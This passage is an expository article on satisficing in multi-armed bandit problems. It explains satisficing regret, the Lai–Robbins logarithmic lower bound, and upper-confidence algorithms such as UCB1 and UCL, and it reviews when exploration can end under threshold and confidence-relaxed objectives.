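# Endless and finite exploration in bandit agents that settle for a good-enough threshold

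## The bandit problem, the threshold, and what it means to stop exploring

A multi-armed bandit problem is a model of repeated choice under uncertainty. An agent (a person, an animal, a computer program) faces K options, called arms. In each of T rounds, it picks one arm, which is called a pull, and collects a reward. The number of rounds, T, is called the horizon. Each arm has its own fixed reward distribution, and each pull draws independently from it. The agent knows none of these distributions at the start. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine. The gambler in the model faces several machines that look identical but pay differently.

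The model fits many situations. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives the examples of a news site that picks a headline for each visitor and counts the clicks, and a shop that tries out prices on its customers. He writes that the original application was medical trials, which were meant to produce useful data while harming patients as little as possible.

The problem is hard because the agent sees only the reward of the arm it pulled. A news site that always shows headline A never finds out whether headline B would do better. If it keeps testing B and B is worse, it loses clicks with every test. The agent has to use the same rounds both to learn about the arms and to earn reward, and this conflict is called the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. How long the agent has to explore depends on its goal, which need not be to find the best arm.

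### Good enough instead of best

The idea of aiming for less than the best goes back to the economist Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Simon doubted that people can do the calculations economic theory expected of them, and proposed that they sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones. In his example, a man selling a house regards $15,000 as acceptable, receives offers one at a time, and takes the first that is high enough. Simon introduced the word "satisficing", from "satisfy" and "suffice", in a second paper in 1956, where he illustrated the idea with a mathematical model of foraging. In *Satisficing* (2022), a survey of the research since then, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs reduce the strategy to an aspiration level and a search.

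Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, which appeared in a journal in 2017, carried the idea over to bandits. The aspiration level becomes a threshold S on the mean reward, and an arm is satisficing if its mean is at least S. (Simon let the aspiration level rise when satisfactory options were easy to find and fall when they were not. Here S stays put.)

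Simon's house seller sees the price of each offer, so he knows at once whether it is high enough, and once he has found a satisfactory offer, no further information could improve his choice. A bandit agent never sees an arm's mean. It sees only single rewards, which scatter around the mean, so a bad arm can look good for a while. "Take the first satisfactory option" is a complete stopping rule for the seller, but the bandit agent still has to decide how much evidence it needs before it calls an arm satisfactory, and what to do if later evidence suggests that it isn't.

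### Two ways of counting losses

Write μ_i for the mean reward of arm i, μ* for the highest of these means, and n_i(T) for the number of times the agent pulls arm i in the first T rounds. E[·] stands for the average over all the luck involved, both in the rewards and in any random choices by the agent. The usual measure of performance is standard regret:

R(T) = Σ_i (μ* − μ_i) · E[n_i(T)]

Each pull of arm i increases the regret by the difference between the best mean, μ*, and the mean of arm i. Regret depends on these means and not on the rewards the agent happened to receive, so a lucky draw from a poor arm does not lower it. Theorists use regret to judge the agent from outside. The agent cannot compute it, as Reverdy and colleagues point out, because it knows neither μ* nor the other means.

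Satisficing regret replaces the best mean with the threshold and ignores every arm that meets it:

R_S(T) = Σ_i max{S − μ_i, 0} · E[n_i(T)]

Each pull of an arm whose mean reward is below the threshold S adds the shortfall to the regret. Pulling any other arm adds no regret, no matter how much better the best arm is.

Reverdy and colleagues simulated a bandit with four arms, whose mean rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each arm's rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The threshold is 2.5, so only arms 3 and 4 are satisficing.

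| Arm | Mean | Cost per pull in standard regret | Cost per pull in satisficing regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Two distances affect how hard the agent's task is in this example. The satisficing gap, from S down to the nearest mean below it, is 0.5. The exceeding gap, from S up to the best mean, is 1.5. The standard deviation of 1 is twice the satisficing gap, so a single pull of arm 2 gives a reward above 2.5 about 31% of the time, and a single pull of arm 3 gives a reward below 2.5 equally often. Averaging reduces these errors gradually. After 16 pulls, the average reward of arm 2 still exceeds 2.5 about 2.3% of the time.

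Suppose the agent tries each arm once and then pulls arms 3, 2, 3 and 3, for eight pulls in total. Because the sequence is given, the formulas use actual pull counts instead of expected ones. The standard regret is 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 11. Only the one pull of arm 1 and the two pulls of arm 2 add to the satisficing regret, which is 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.5. If the agent then pulls arm 3 for another thousand rounds, its standard regret rises to 1,011 because every pull of a suboptimal arm counts as a mistake, but its satisficing regret stays at 2.5 because arm 3 meets the threshold.

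The max in the formula prevents a surplus on one pull from offsetting a shortfall on another. The means of the arms chosen in the eight pulls add up to 21, and eight times the threshold is 20, so netting surpluses against shortfalls would put the agent 1 ahead and hide the three pulls on arms that were not good enough. Netting would also let an agent keep pulling arm 1 for ever without penalty, as long as it pulled arm 4 equally often. Such an agent's satisficing regret grows by an average of 0.75 per round.

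Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, write that there is "no benefit in overfulfilling" the threshold. Their printed definition of satisficing regret is slightly looser than that, because in each round it averages over the arms the agent might pick before comparing the result with S. An agent that tosses a coin between arms 1 and 4 expects a mean of exactly 2.5, so it would have no satisficing regret under this definition. But the paper's proofs use the sum given above, which compares each arm with S separately. That sum is never smaller than the printed quantity, so an upper bound on the sum also applies to the printed quantity.

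Satisficing regret is informative only when the threshold is reachable, meaning that at least one arm meets it. With S at 4.5 in the four-arm example, even the best arm falls short by 0.5, so satisficing regret grows by at least that much every round whatever the agent does. Researchers use standard regret in such cases, as Michel and colleagues do. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024) likewise uses satisficing regret for reachable thresholds and standard regret for unreachable ones. Some theorems depend on whether an arm exactly at S counts as meeting it, but this doesn't affect the example with S at 2.5, since both satisficing arms are well above it.

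### Three meanings of "stopping"

Reverdy and colleagues reported that agents explore continually under some of their satisficing objectives and only a finite number of times under others. "A finite number of times" can mean at least three things, and not all of them imply that the agent performs well. Let B(T) be the number of pulls of arms below S in the first T rounds. In the eight-pull sequence above, B(8) is 3.

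In the strictest sense, exploration is finite if there is a number C such that the expected number of bad pulls, E[B(T)], is at most C for every horizon T. C may depend on the number of arms, their means and the threshold, but not on T. This is the sense that matters for regret, because bounding the expected number of bad pulls is equivalent to bounding satisficing regret, up to a constant factor. In the four-arm example, each bad pull adds between 0.5 and 1.5 to the regret, so R_S(T) lies between 0.5 and 1.5 times E[B(T)].

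The opposite is continual exploration, where the expected number of pulls of inferior arms grows without bound as T increases, and so is infinite over an endless run. The growth is typically logarithmic, which is slow. For example, a count of 5 log T (with natural logarithms) is about 35 after a thousand rounds and 69 after a million.

In a weaker sense, an agent stops exploring if, with probability one, it makes only finitely many bad pulls when it plays forever. The number of bad pulls can differ from run to run, and there may be no upper limit that holds for every run.

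If the average number of bad pulls over all runs stays below some ceiling C at every horizon, then the bad pulls eventually end with probability one. Suppose instead that, with some probability p above zero, they never ended. For any number m, the count in those runs eventually passes m, so for a long enough horizon the average over all runs is at least about p times m. With a large enough m, this average exceeds C, which is a contradiction, so p must be zero.

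An agent can stop making bad pulls in every run and still have expected satisficing regret with no upper limit. For example, an agent might make all its bad pulls at the start, N of them, where N is random and reaches m or more with probability 1/m. N is finite in every run, so the bad pulls always end. But the expected number of them within T rounds is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/T, which is about 7.5 for a thousand rounds and 14.4 for a million, and grows like log T. This growth comes from a small number of runs in which the bad pulls continue for an extremely long time, and a proof that deals only with single runs may not account for it.

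An agent settles if, from some round on, it always pulls the same arm. Whether it settles depends only on which arms it pulls, not on their means or the threshold. An agent that switches between arms 3 and 4 forever never settles, yet it has no satisficing regret. If it instead pulls arm 1 in every round, it settles immediately but incurs regret of 1.5 per round.

More sensible agents have the same problem. One such agent applies Simon's selling rule literally to the four arms. It tries them in order, keeps the first one whose reward is 2.5 or more, and starts again from arm 1 if none qualifies. It usually settles within the first three pulls, and in about 36% of runs it settles on arm 1 or arm 2. Averaged over all runs, it then loses about a quarter of a unit per round, or roughly 2,500 units over 10,000 rounds.

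More testing makes the mistake rarer but does not remove it. If the agent pulls each arm 16 times before judging it, it ends up with arm 2 in about 2.3% of runs, and the average loss falls to a little over 0.01 per round. That loss is still fixed, so the regret is proportional to T. Michel and colleagues show more generally that strategies that explore first and exploit afterwards have linear regret if they have even a small probability of error, because the agent never goes back to check. Over a long enough horizon, linear regret exceeds logarithmic regret, so an agent that settles after a fixed amount of testing does worse than one that keeps exploring at a logarithmic rate.

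According to the 2017 paper, an agent content with limited confidence will "settle on a set of acceptable options after finite time". "Acceptable" here means acceptable by the agent's own current estimate, which may be wrong.

If an agent seeks the best arm, its expected number of pulls of inferior arms must grow at least like log T. If it only seeks an arm that meets a threshold S, when can its expected number of pulls of arms below S stay under a bound that does not depend on T, and when must that number keep growing? And where exploration does end, has the agent found an arm that is good enough, or has it only stopped checking?

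## Why an agent that wants the best arm can never stop exploring

An agent that settles after a fixed amount of testing has linear regret. It could test for longer when the horizon T is longer, but it would need to know how much longer. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, found that an agent seeking the best arm has to pull every inferior arm a number of times that grows at least in proportion to log T.

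### The Lai–Robbins bound

No lower bound of this kind can hold for every agent. In the four-arm example, an agent that pulls arm 4 in every round and ignores the rewards has no regret, but only because arm 4 happens to be the best. If arms 1 and 4 traded places, it would lose 3 units per round. Lai and Robbins exclude such agents by requiring regret to grow more slowly than any positive power of T, such as √T or T^0.01, on every bandit problem in the family under study. This condition allows logarithmic growth but rules out linear growth.

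Write Δ_i = μ* − μ_i for the gap between the best mean and the mean of arm i. If the agent meets the condition, then for every arm with a positive gap

E[n_i(T)] ≥ (1/D_i + o(1)) · log T

Here o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as T grows, and D_i is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reward distribution of arm i and that of the best arm. This divergence is the average evidence that one reward from arm i gives against the best arm's distribution. The evidence in a reward is the logarithm of the ratio of its likelihood under arm i's distribution to its likelihood under the best arm's. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and ten independent pulls supply, on average, ten times the evidence of one. Slivkins also explains the definition through the problem of deciding which of two distributions produced a set of data.

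For normal rewards with a common standard deviation σ, the divergence is Δ_i²/(2σ²), and the bound becomes (2σ²/Δ_i²) · log T. Noisier rewards raise it and a wider gap lowers it. With a gap of 1 and a variance of 1, it is 2 log T, or about 14 pulls in a thousand rounds and 28 in a million. The four-arm example has three inferior arms:

| Arm | Gap to the best arm | Bound at T = 1,000 | Bound at T = 1,000,000 |
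|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 pulls | 3.1 pulls |
| 2 | 2 | 3.5 pulls | 6.9 pulls |
| 3 | 1 | 13.8 pulls | 27.6 pulls |

Most of the unavoidable exploration goes to arm 3, which is the hardest to tell apart from the best arm.

Lai and Robbins also prove that the probability of pulling arm i fewer than, say, 0.99 · log T / D_i times tends to zero as T grows, so this growth occurs in typical runs, not just a few unusual ones. An agent that plays forever under one fixed rule therefore returns to each inferior arm infinitely often, with probability one, and so fails to stop exploring in the weaker sense as well as the strict one.

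The numbers in the table are only the leading term of a bound for long horizons, and they can be far off at short ones. With a gap of 0.01 and a variance of 1, the formula gives about 156,000 pulls in the first 2,500 rounds, which is impossible. As Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2018) describe in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, the agent cannot distinguish the arms at first, so it spreads its pulls almost evenly and its regret grows almost linearly. Regret grows logarithmically only once the agent has identified the best arm with high confidence and further pulls merely confirm it. For the gap of 0.01 and four arms, their theorem implies that the inferior arm gets at least an eighth of the pulls at any horizon up to 2,500 rounds. The theorem covers every strategy that, on every problem, gives a best arm at least its equal share of pulls. Garivier and colleagues warn that in applications with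 many arms the logarithmic phase may never begin.

### Why it takes about log T pulls to rule out an arm

Suppose an agent in the four-arm example has pulled arm 3 n times, has seen an average reward near 3, and now neglects it. The same rewards could have come from a world in which arm 3 has a mean just above 4 but happened to give low rewards. In that world arm 3 is the best arm, and neglecting it is a mistake in every remaining round. Only pulls of arm 3 can help the agent tell the two worlds apart, because the other arms have the same reward distributions in both.

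After n pulls, an arm with a mean of 4 has an average as low as 3 with a probability of roughly exp(−n/2), where 1/2 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence for a gap of 1. After 14 pulls, this probability is about 1 in 1,100. If the agent then gives up on arm 3 for good, the expected number of wasted rounds is about one over a horizon of a thousand rounds, about 900 over a million, and about 900,000 over a billion, so 14 pulls are enough for the shortest horizon but far too few for the other two.

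To keep the expected waste near one round, the agent must reduce the error probability to about 1/T. Setting exp(−n/2) equal to 1/T gives n = 2 log T, which is the Lai–Robbins number. With half as many pulls, the error probability is 1/√T and the expected waste is about √T rounds, which violates the condition on the agent.

Garivier and colleagues turn this reasoning into a proof of a few lines. They compare the true problem with a modified one that differs only in arm i, which now has a mean above μ*. Let D be the divergence between the two versions of arm i, and let E′ stand for the average in the modified problem. For any strategy,

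E[n_i(T)] · D ≥ (1 − E[n_i(T)]/T) · log( T / (T − E′[n_i(T)]) ) − log 2

The left side is the average evidence that the agent collects from arm i about which problem it faces, and the right side reflects how differently the agent behaves in the two problems. In the modified problem every arm except i is inferior, and T − E′[n_i(T)] is the expected number of pulls of those arms. By the condition on the agent, this number is eventually smaller than T^a for any a > 0, so the logarithm on the right is at least (1 − a) · log T. In the true problem arm i is inferior, so the fraction E[n_i(T)]/T goes to zero. Dividing by D, and letting the mean of the modified arm approach μ* from above, gives the Lai–Robbins bound for normal rewards.

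The proof depends on the modified problem being possible. Garivier and colleagues note that the bound is trivial if no possible arm has a mean above μ*. This would happen, for example, if all rewards lay between 0 and 1 and the best arm always gave a reward of 1. So the agent has to keep exploring because it cannot rule out that a neglected arm is better, even when its estimate of the arm it prefers is very accurate.

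### A two-armed problem with a complete proof

Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013), in *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits*, give an example that needs no condition on the agent and holds at every horizon. Arm 1 always pays exactly 0. Arm 2 pays normally distributed rewards with variance 1, and its mean is +Δ in a good world and −Δ in a bad one. The agent knows all of this, including the size of Δ, but not which world it is in. Whatever it does, its regret in at least one of the two worlds is at least

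log(TΔ²/2) / (4Δ)

The proof compares two losses. Let x be the expected number of pulls of arm 2 in the bad world. Each of these pulls loses Δ, so regret in the bad world is Δx, and the agent does well there by keeping x small.

But the agent learns only from arm 2. The arm's means in the two worlds are 2Δ apart, so each pull provides (2Δ)²/2 = 2Δ² of evidence on average, for an expected total of 2Δ²x in the bad world. By a standard result on hypothesis testing, when any rule uses data to decide between two worlds, the probabilities of its two possible mistakes add up to at least ½ · exp(−D), where D is the divergence between the data in one world and the data in the other. The agent's choice in each round is such a rule, with D at most 2Δ²x. Pulling arm 2 is a mistake in the bad world, pulling arm 1 is a mistake in the good world, and either mistake adds Δ to the regret. Over T rounds, the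 regrets in the two worlds therefore add up to at least (TΔ/2) · exp(−2Δ²x), and the larger of them is at least half of that.

The larger regret is thus at least Δx and also at least (TΔ/4) · exp(−2Δ²x), so it is at least their average:

(Δ/2) · ( x + (T/4) · exp(−2Δ²x) )

Raising x increases the loss from exploring and reduces the loss from ignorance. Their sum is smallest when x = log(TΔ²/2) / (2Δ²), and substituting this value gives the bound plus a small positive term that the theorem drops.

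With Δ = 0.5, the bound is ½ · log(T/8), which is about 2.4 after a thousand rounds, 5.9 after a million and 9.3 after a billion. The value of x that minimises the sum rises from about 10 pulls to 23 and then 37. These losses are small, but they grow without limit. An agent can avoid regret in the good world by always pulling arm 2, but it then loses half a unit per round in the bad world.

Regret grows logarithmically because the agent has to pull an arm to learn about it, not just because rewards are noisy. If the agent could see both arms' rewards in every round, whichever arm it pulled, it could choose arm 2 whenever that arm's average so far was positive. Its errors would become exponentially rarer, and with Δ = 0.5 its total expected regret would stay below 5 at any horizon. Bubeck and colleagues make the same comparison in general terms. Knowing Δ alone does not remove the logarithmic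 growth, but they show that an agent that knows both Δ and μ* can keep its regret bounded.

### How upper-confidence algorithms keep returning

Lower bounds don't show whether any practical rule explores at the minimum rate. Lai and Robbins constructed rules that do, at least for long horizons. Each rule picks a leader, the arm with the highest average among those it has pulled often enough. It then goes through the arms in turn and computes an upper confidence bound for each, an optimistic estimate that the arm's true mean is unlikely to exceed. It pulls the arm if this bound is at least as high as the leader's average.

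Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, simplified this idea in their algorithm UCB1, for rewards between 0 and 1. After one pull of each arm, UCB1 always pulls the arm with the highest index:

average reward of arm i so far + √(2 log t / n_i)

Here t is the current round and n_i is the number of times the agent has pulled arm i. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty, so an arm can have a high index either because its rewards have been high or because the agent has seldom pulled it. While the agent doesn't pull an arm, n_i stays fixed but log t keeps growing, so the bonus grows too. An arm with 50 pulls has a bonus of 0.53 at round 1,000 and 0.74 at round 1,000,000. Eventually its index overtakes the leader's and the agent pulls it again. That pull increases n_i and shrinks the bonus, which then starts to grow again.

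The Upper Credible Limit algorithm, or UCL, works in a similar way for normal rewards. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, in *Modeling Human Decision-making in Generalized Gaussian Multi-armed Bandits* (2013), developed it partly to reproduce how people behave in bandit experiments, and later adapted it to satisficing. UCL keeps a belief about each arm's mean, in the form of a normal distribution. At round t, it gives each arm the value that the mean exceeds with a probability of only about 1/t according to this belief, and it pulls the arm with the highest value. For an agent with no prior information, the index is

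average reward of arm i so far + (σ/√n_i) · Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/t)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. This number is 3.1 at round 1,000 and 4.8 at round 1,000,000. It has no upper limit, because the error level 1/t keeps shrinking.

In the two-armed problem, the agent always returns to arm 2, but after longer and longer waits. Suppose Δ is 0.5, the world is the bad one, and the average of arm 2 stays at its true value of −0.5. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 0, so its index is 0, and UCL pulls arm 2 whenever that arm's bonus exceeds 0.5. The 51st pull of arm 2 comes at about round 4,900 and the next about 700 rounds later. The 101st comes at about round 3.5 million, and the next nearly half a million rounds later.

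The error level is set to 1/t because an agent that picks a bad arm at round t with a probability of about 1/t makes about log T such errors in expectation over T rounds. The original proof that UCL achieves logarithmic regret wrongly treated the number of pulls of an arm as independent of the arm's rewards. An arm with unlucky early rewards actually gets fewer pulls. A correction appended to the paper lowers the error level to roughly 1/t^a, where the exponent a is slightly above 4/3, and regret remains logarithmic. Its upper bound on the pulls of an inferior arm has a leading term of just over (8σ²/Δ_i²) · log T, about four times the Lai–Robbins minimum.

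### Why neglect does not correct itself

Both algorithms return to arms that look bad because overestimating an arm has different consequences from underestimating it. Consider a simpler agent that tries each of the four arms once and then always pulls the arm with the highest average. If arm 1 happens to give a reward of 5 on its first pull, the agent may choose it again, but further rewards soon lower its average towards 1 and the agent switches to another arm. Overestimating an arm leads to more pulls of that arm, and these correct the estimate.

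Now suppose arm 4 gives a reward of only 1.9 on its first pull, which has a probability of about 2% for a reward that low, while arm 3 gives 3.2 and has the highest average. The agent pulls arm 3, whose average settles near 3 and almost certainly never drops to 1.9, so the agent never tries arm 4 again and loses 1 unit per round forever. It cannot detect the mistake from arm 3's rewards, because they follow the same distribution whether the mean of arm 4 is 4 or 2.

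## Eight satisficing objectives and the original claim

An agent that never stops exploring has two goals: to find the best arm and to be certain that it has found it. Reverdy and colleagues relaxed these goals separately. Their agent may accept any arm with a mean above the threshold S, which they call satisfaction, and limited confidence that an arm is good enough, which they call sufficiency. One of their motivating examples is a robot that must change how it moves after damage, such as a failed actuator. To speed up the search, its designers looked for any control policy that performed above a set level instead of the best one.

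The agent can keep or relax each demand, which gives four objectives for mean rewards. Four more apply the same scheme to single rewards, with a threshold on the probability that a reward is high enough. Means are the right measure when many small rewards add up, as when an animal makes many foraging decisions a day and needs a minimum daily amount of food.

An earlier conference paper, Reverdy and Leonard's *Satisficing in Gaussian bandit problems* (2014), had only one satisficing objective, which counted how often single rewards reached a threshold. Regret under that objective grows logarithmically, because an agent that maximises the count is still looking for a best arm, the one most likely to give a high enough reward. The idea that an agent might explore only a finite number of times came later, with the larger scheme of eight objectives.

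### Satisfaction and sufficiency

Whether an arm is satisficing is a fixed fact about its mean. (The 2017 paper writes the condition as μ_i > S in one place and as μ_i ≥ S in another, which matters only if a mean equals S exactly.) The agent does not know this fact, so it forms a belief from the rewards it has seen. Suppose it starts with no information, knows the standard deviation σ of the rewards, and has pulled arm i n_i times. Its belief that the arm's mean exceeds S is then

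p_i = Φ( √n_i · (average reward of arm i − S) / σ )

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. The agent is sufficiently confident in the arm if p_i is at least 1 − δ. The confidence parameter δ is the doubt it is willing to accept. With S at 2.5, δ at 0.05 and an average of exactly 3 for arm 3, the belief is 87% after five pulls and passes 95% at the eleventh.

Both ideas enter the definition of regret. If the agent pulls arm i in round t, its regret for that round is

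r_t = max{S − μ_i, 0} · 1[p_i < 1 − δ]

The last factor is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The agent therefore incurs regret only if the arm falls short of S and the agent is not yet confident in it. Once its belief reaches 1 − δ, further pulls of the arm add no regret, even if the belief is wrong.

Arm 2 in the four-arm example falls short of the threshold by 0.5. Before the first pull, the agent gives it an even chance of being satisficing, and the pull adds 0.5 to the regret. If the reward is 4.2, the belief that the arm is satisficing rises to 95.5%, and the second pull adds nothing. If the second pull then gives a reward of 2, the average drops to 3.1 and the belief to 80%, so the third pull adds 0.5. The three pulls add 1 to the regret under this definition, and 1.5 under the satisficing regret R_S(T), which doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs.

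With δ = 0, the two measures agree for normal rewards because the belief never reaches 100%, so every pull of an arm below S counts. With δ = 1, which the 2017 definitions allow, the agent incurs no regret whatever it does.

Reverdy and colleagues combine two ranges of S with two ranges of δ:

| Threshold | Agent seeks certainty (δ = 0) | Agent accepts some doubt (δ > 0) |
|---|---|---|
| S above the second-best mean | Standard bandit | δ-sufficing |
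| S at or below the second-best mean | Satisfaction in mean reward | (S, δ)-satisficing |

If S is above the second-best mean, only one arm can meet it, so looking for a satisficing arm is the same as looking for the best arm. In the four-arm example the second-best mean is 3, so a threshold of 3.5 belongs in the upper row and 2.5 in the lower one. The paper assumes throughout that S is reachable.

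The rows also differ in what the agent knows. The algorithms for the standard bandit and for δ-sufficing only compare the arms with one another and do not use the value of S. The algorithms for the two objectives in the lower row compare each arm with a known S.

### The claim as published

According to the 2017 paper, an agent with δ = 0 "will never stop exploring", because noisy rewards cannot make it certain in finite time, and its regret must grow at least as fast as log T. An agent with δ above 0 needs only finite evidence, so it stops exploring and its regret stays below a bound that does not depend on T.

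On this account, whether exploration ends depends on δ rather than the threshold. An agent that insists on certainty explores for ever, whether it wants the best arm or would settle for any mean above 2.5. If it accepts a 5% doubt, it can stop, even when it wants the best arm.

The calculation behind the Lai–Robbins bound makes this plausible. Reducing the error probability to 1/T took 2 log T pulls of arm 3, but reducing it to a fixed δ takes only 2 log(1/δ), which does not depend on the horizon T. For δ = 0.05, this is about 6 pulls.

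Later work revised both halves of the claim. Hüyük and Tekin (2019), in *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit*, and then Michel and colleagues proved that regret can stay bounded even when δ = 0. For δ > 0, Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2021), in *Correction to “Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems”*, replaced the constant bounds with bounds that grow very slowly with T.

### Four bounds from earlier work

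Reverdy and colleagues obtained their lower bounds by matching each objective with a problem that other researchers had already analysed and using the known bound for that problem.

The standard bandit has the Lai–Robbins bound. For satisfaction in mean reward, the bound comes from Anantharam, Varaiya and Walrand (1987), *Asymptotically efficient allocation rules for the multiarmed bandit problem with multiple plays*. Their agent pulls a fixed number of arms, m, in every round, so it must identify the m best arms. Each arm outside this group again needs a number of pulls proportional to log T, but the divergence in the bound is between that arm and the worst arm in the group instead of the best arm overall. The 2017 paper sets m equal to the number of satisficing arms and treats the two problems as equivalent, a step that Michel and colleagues later rejected.

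In the four-arm example, m is 2 and the worst satisficing arm is arm 3, with a mean of 3. Arm 2's mean is 1 lower, so it would need at least 2 log T pulls, or about 14 in a thousand rounds. Arm 1's mean is 2 lower, so it would need a quarter as many. The bound depends on the threshold only through the number of arms that meet it, so it is the same for S = 2.1 and S = 2.9.

The two bounds for δ > 0 come from research on a different task, in which the agent pulls arms until it is ready to name a good one and then stops. Its success is measured by the number of pulls it needs, called the sample complexity, regardless of the rewards it collects. In *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2004) proved a lower bound on the expected number of pulls an agent needs to name, with probability at least 1 − δ, an arm whose mean is within ε of the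 best. The bound grows in proportion to log(1/δ)/ε². For the δ-sufficing objective, the 2017 paper replaces ε with the gap of each inferior arm and uses the result as a minimum number of pulls of that arm.

The (S, δ)-satisficing objective uses a generalisation of this task called Explore-m, in which the agent has to name m good arms instead of one. The 2017 paper again sets m to the number of satisficing arms. It takes ε to be the distance between S and the worst of them, and obtains a minimum for the total number of pulls:

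K / (18,375 · ε²) · log( m / (8δ) )

This bound is far too weak to be of much use in practical problems. In the four-arm example, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, it requires only 0.0014 pulls. It also counts pulls of satisficing arms, which add no regret. Reverdy and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and leave a better bound as an open problem.

Neither of the bounds for δ > 0 contains T, and the paper takes this as a sign that regret can stay bounded. But a lower bound cannot show that any agent achieves it, so the evidence for finite exploration has to come from the algorithms. The meaning of δ also changes between results. In the sample-complexity results it is the probability, over repeated runs, that the agent's final answer is wrong, while in the 2017 regret formula it is the agent's own remaining uncertainty about the arm it is pulling.

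### The algorithms

All four algorithms are versions of UCL, whose index adds a bonus of (σ/√n_i) · Φ⁻¹(1 − α) to an arm's average reward. They differ in the error level α and in how the agent uses the index:

| Objective | Arm the agent pulls | Error level α |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bandit | The arm with the highest index | 1/t |
| Satisfaction in mean reward | Any arm whose index is at least S | 1/t |
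| δ-sufficing | The arm with the highest index | δ/2 |
| (S, δ)-satisficing | Any arm whose index is at least S | δ/3 |

The arms whose index is at least S form the eligible set. If the set is empty, the agent pulls the arm with the highest index. Otherwise it may pull any eligible arm, including the one it pulled last, even if another arm has a higher index.

With a fixed error level, the bonus of a neglected arm stays constant instead of growing. For δ = 0.05, the δ-sufficing agent uses a bonus of 1.96σ/√n_i, which is half the width of a 95% confidence interval. Suppose the averages in the four-arm example equal the true means. After four pulls of arm 3, its index is 3.98. The index of arm 4 stays above 4 however often the agent pulls it, so the agent stays with arm 4 and never returns to arm 3.

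The eligible set behaves similarly. With δ = 0.05 and an average of 2, arm 2 drops out of the set after 19 pulls, when its index falls to 2.49. It returns only if the set becomes empty. With an error level of 1/t, arm 2 needs 39 pulls to be ineligible at round 1,000 and 91 at round 1,000,000, so an arm that goes unpulled becomes eligible again from time to time.

The upper bound for satisfaction in mean reward assumes normal rewards with variance 1 and at least one arm whose mean is strictly above S. The agent can pull an arm i whose mean is below S by g_i either because the arm's index has reached S or because the eligible set is empty and arm i has the highest index.

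After at most about 8 log T / g_i² pulls of arm i, the arm's bonus is less than half of g_i. From then on, its index can reach S only if its average exceeds its true mean by more than the bonus. In the original proof, this error has probability 1/t in round t.

If the eligible set is empty, the agent pulls arm i only if the average of arm i is too high by a whole bonus or the average of the best arm is too low by a whole bonus. The proof again gives each error a probability of 1/t. Three errors per round, added up over T rounds, contribute at most 3(1 + log T) pulls. With one more for rounding, the total is

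E[n_i(T)] ≤ (8/g_i² + 3) · log T + 4

For arm 2, with a shortfall of 0.5, this is 35 log T + 4, or about 246 pulls in a thousand rounds. The published lower bound for this arm is about 14. The paper calls an algorithm efficient if its regret grows at the same rate as the lower bound, up to a constant factor, and for arm 2 that factor is about 17.

The same three errors explain the level δ/3. Each has a probability of at most δ/3, so the agent picks a bad arm with a probability of at most δ. The δ-sufficing agent has no eligible set and can make only two of the errors, so it uses δ/2. Because the error level is fixed, the number of pulls needed to shrink the bonus no longer depends on T. For (S, δ)-satisficing, the theorem limits it to

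(4σ²/g_i²) · (Φ⁻¹(1 − δ/3))² + 1

With δ = 0.05, this is about 73 pulls for arm 2 and 9 for arm 1, at any horizon. For δ-sufficing, the formula uses δ/2 instead of δ/3 and the gap to the best arm instead of g_i.

These two theorems bound only the number of rounds in which the agent picks a bad arm with probability greater than δ. In later rounds, it may still pick one with probability up to δ.

Reverdy and colleagues proved their theorems for agents without prior information, but the algorithms can also start from a belief about the arms, including that some arms have similar means. They also describe versions for rewards with unknown variance and for rewards that lie within a known range.

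### The simulations

Reverdy and colleagues ran the four algorithms on the four-arm example and averaged the regret over 100 runs. The agents seeking the best arm incurred regret on arms 1, 2 and 3, while those with the threshold of 2.5 incurred it only on arms 1 and 2. The two agents that accepted some doubt used δ = 0.05.

The theorems give the following limits on total regret for this bandit, which the paper plotted alongside the simulated curves:

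| Objective | Limit at T = 1,000 | Limit at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bandit | 202 | 386 |
| Satisfaction in mean reward | 197 | 386 |
| δ-sufficing | 34 | 34 |
| (S, δ)-satisficing | 50 | 50 |

Lowering the standard from the best arm to a mean of 2.5 hardly changes the limits for δ = 0. The lower standard makes arm 3 acceptable, but arm 2 is now only 0.5 below the standard instead of 2, so the agent needs many more pulls to rule it out. For the same reason, the lower standard raises the limit for δ = 0.05. Accepting a 5% doubt reduces the limits much more than lowering the standard does, and they no longer grow with T.

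The simulated regret followed the same pattern and stayed well below the limits. It grew logarithmically for the standard bandit and for satisfaction in mean reward, and levelled off for δ-sufficing and (S, δ)-satisficing.

The plateaus are weaker evidence for finite exploration than they look. The 2017 definition of regret excludes pulls of bad arms that the agent is already confident in, so regret can level off while such pulls continue. An average over 100 runs can also easily miss a mistake that happens in one run out of several hundred.

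The logarithmic curve for satisfaction in mean reward does not prove that regret grows forever when δ = 0 either. The simulation is finite, and the upper bound only shows that regret grows no faster than log T. The result also depends on how the agent chooses among eligible arms, which the algorithm does not specify. If the agent last pulled arm 3 and that arm's average stays above 2.5, arm 3 remains eligible, and the agent may pull it in every later round.

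## How a known, reachable threshold lets exploration end

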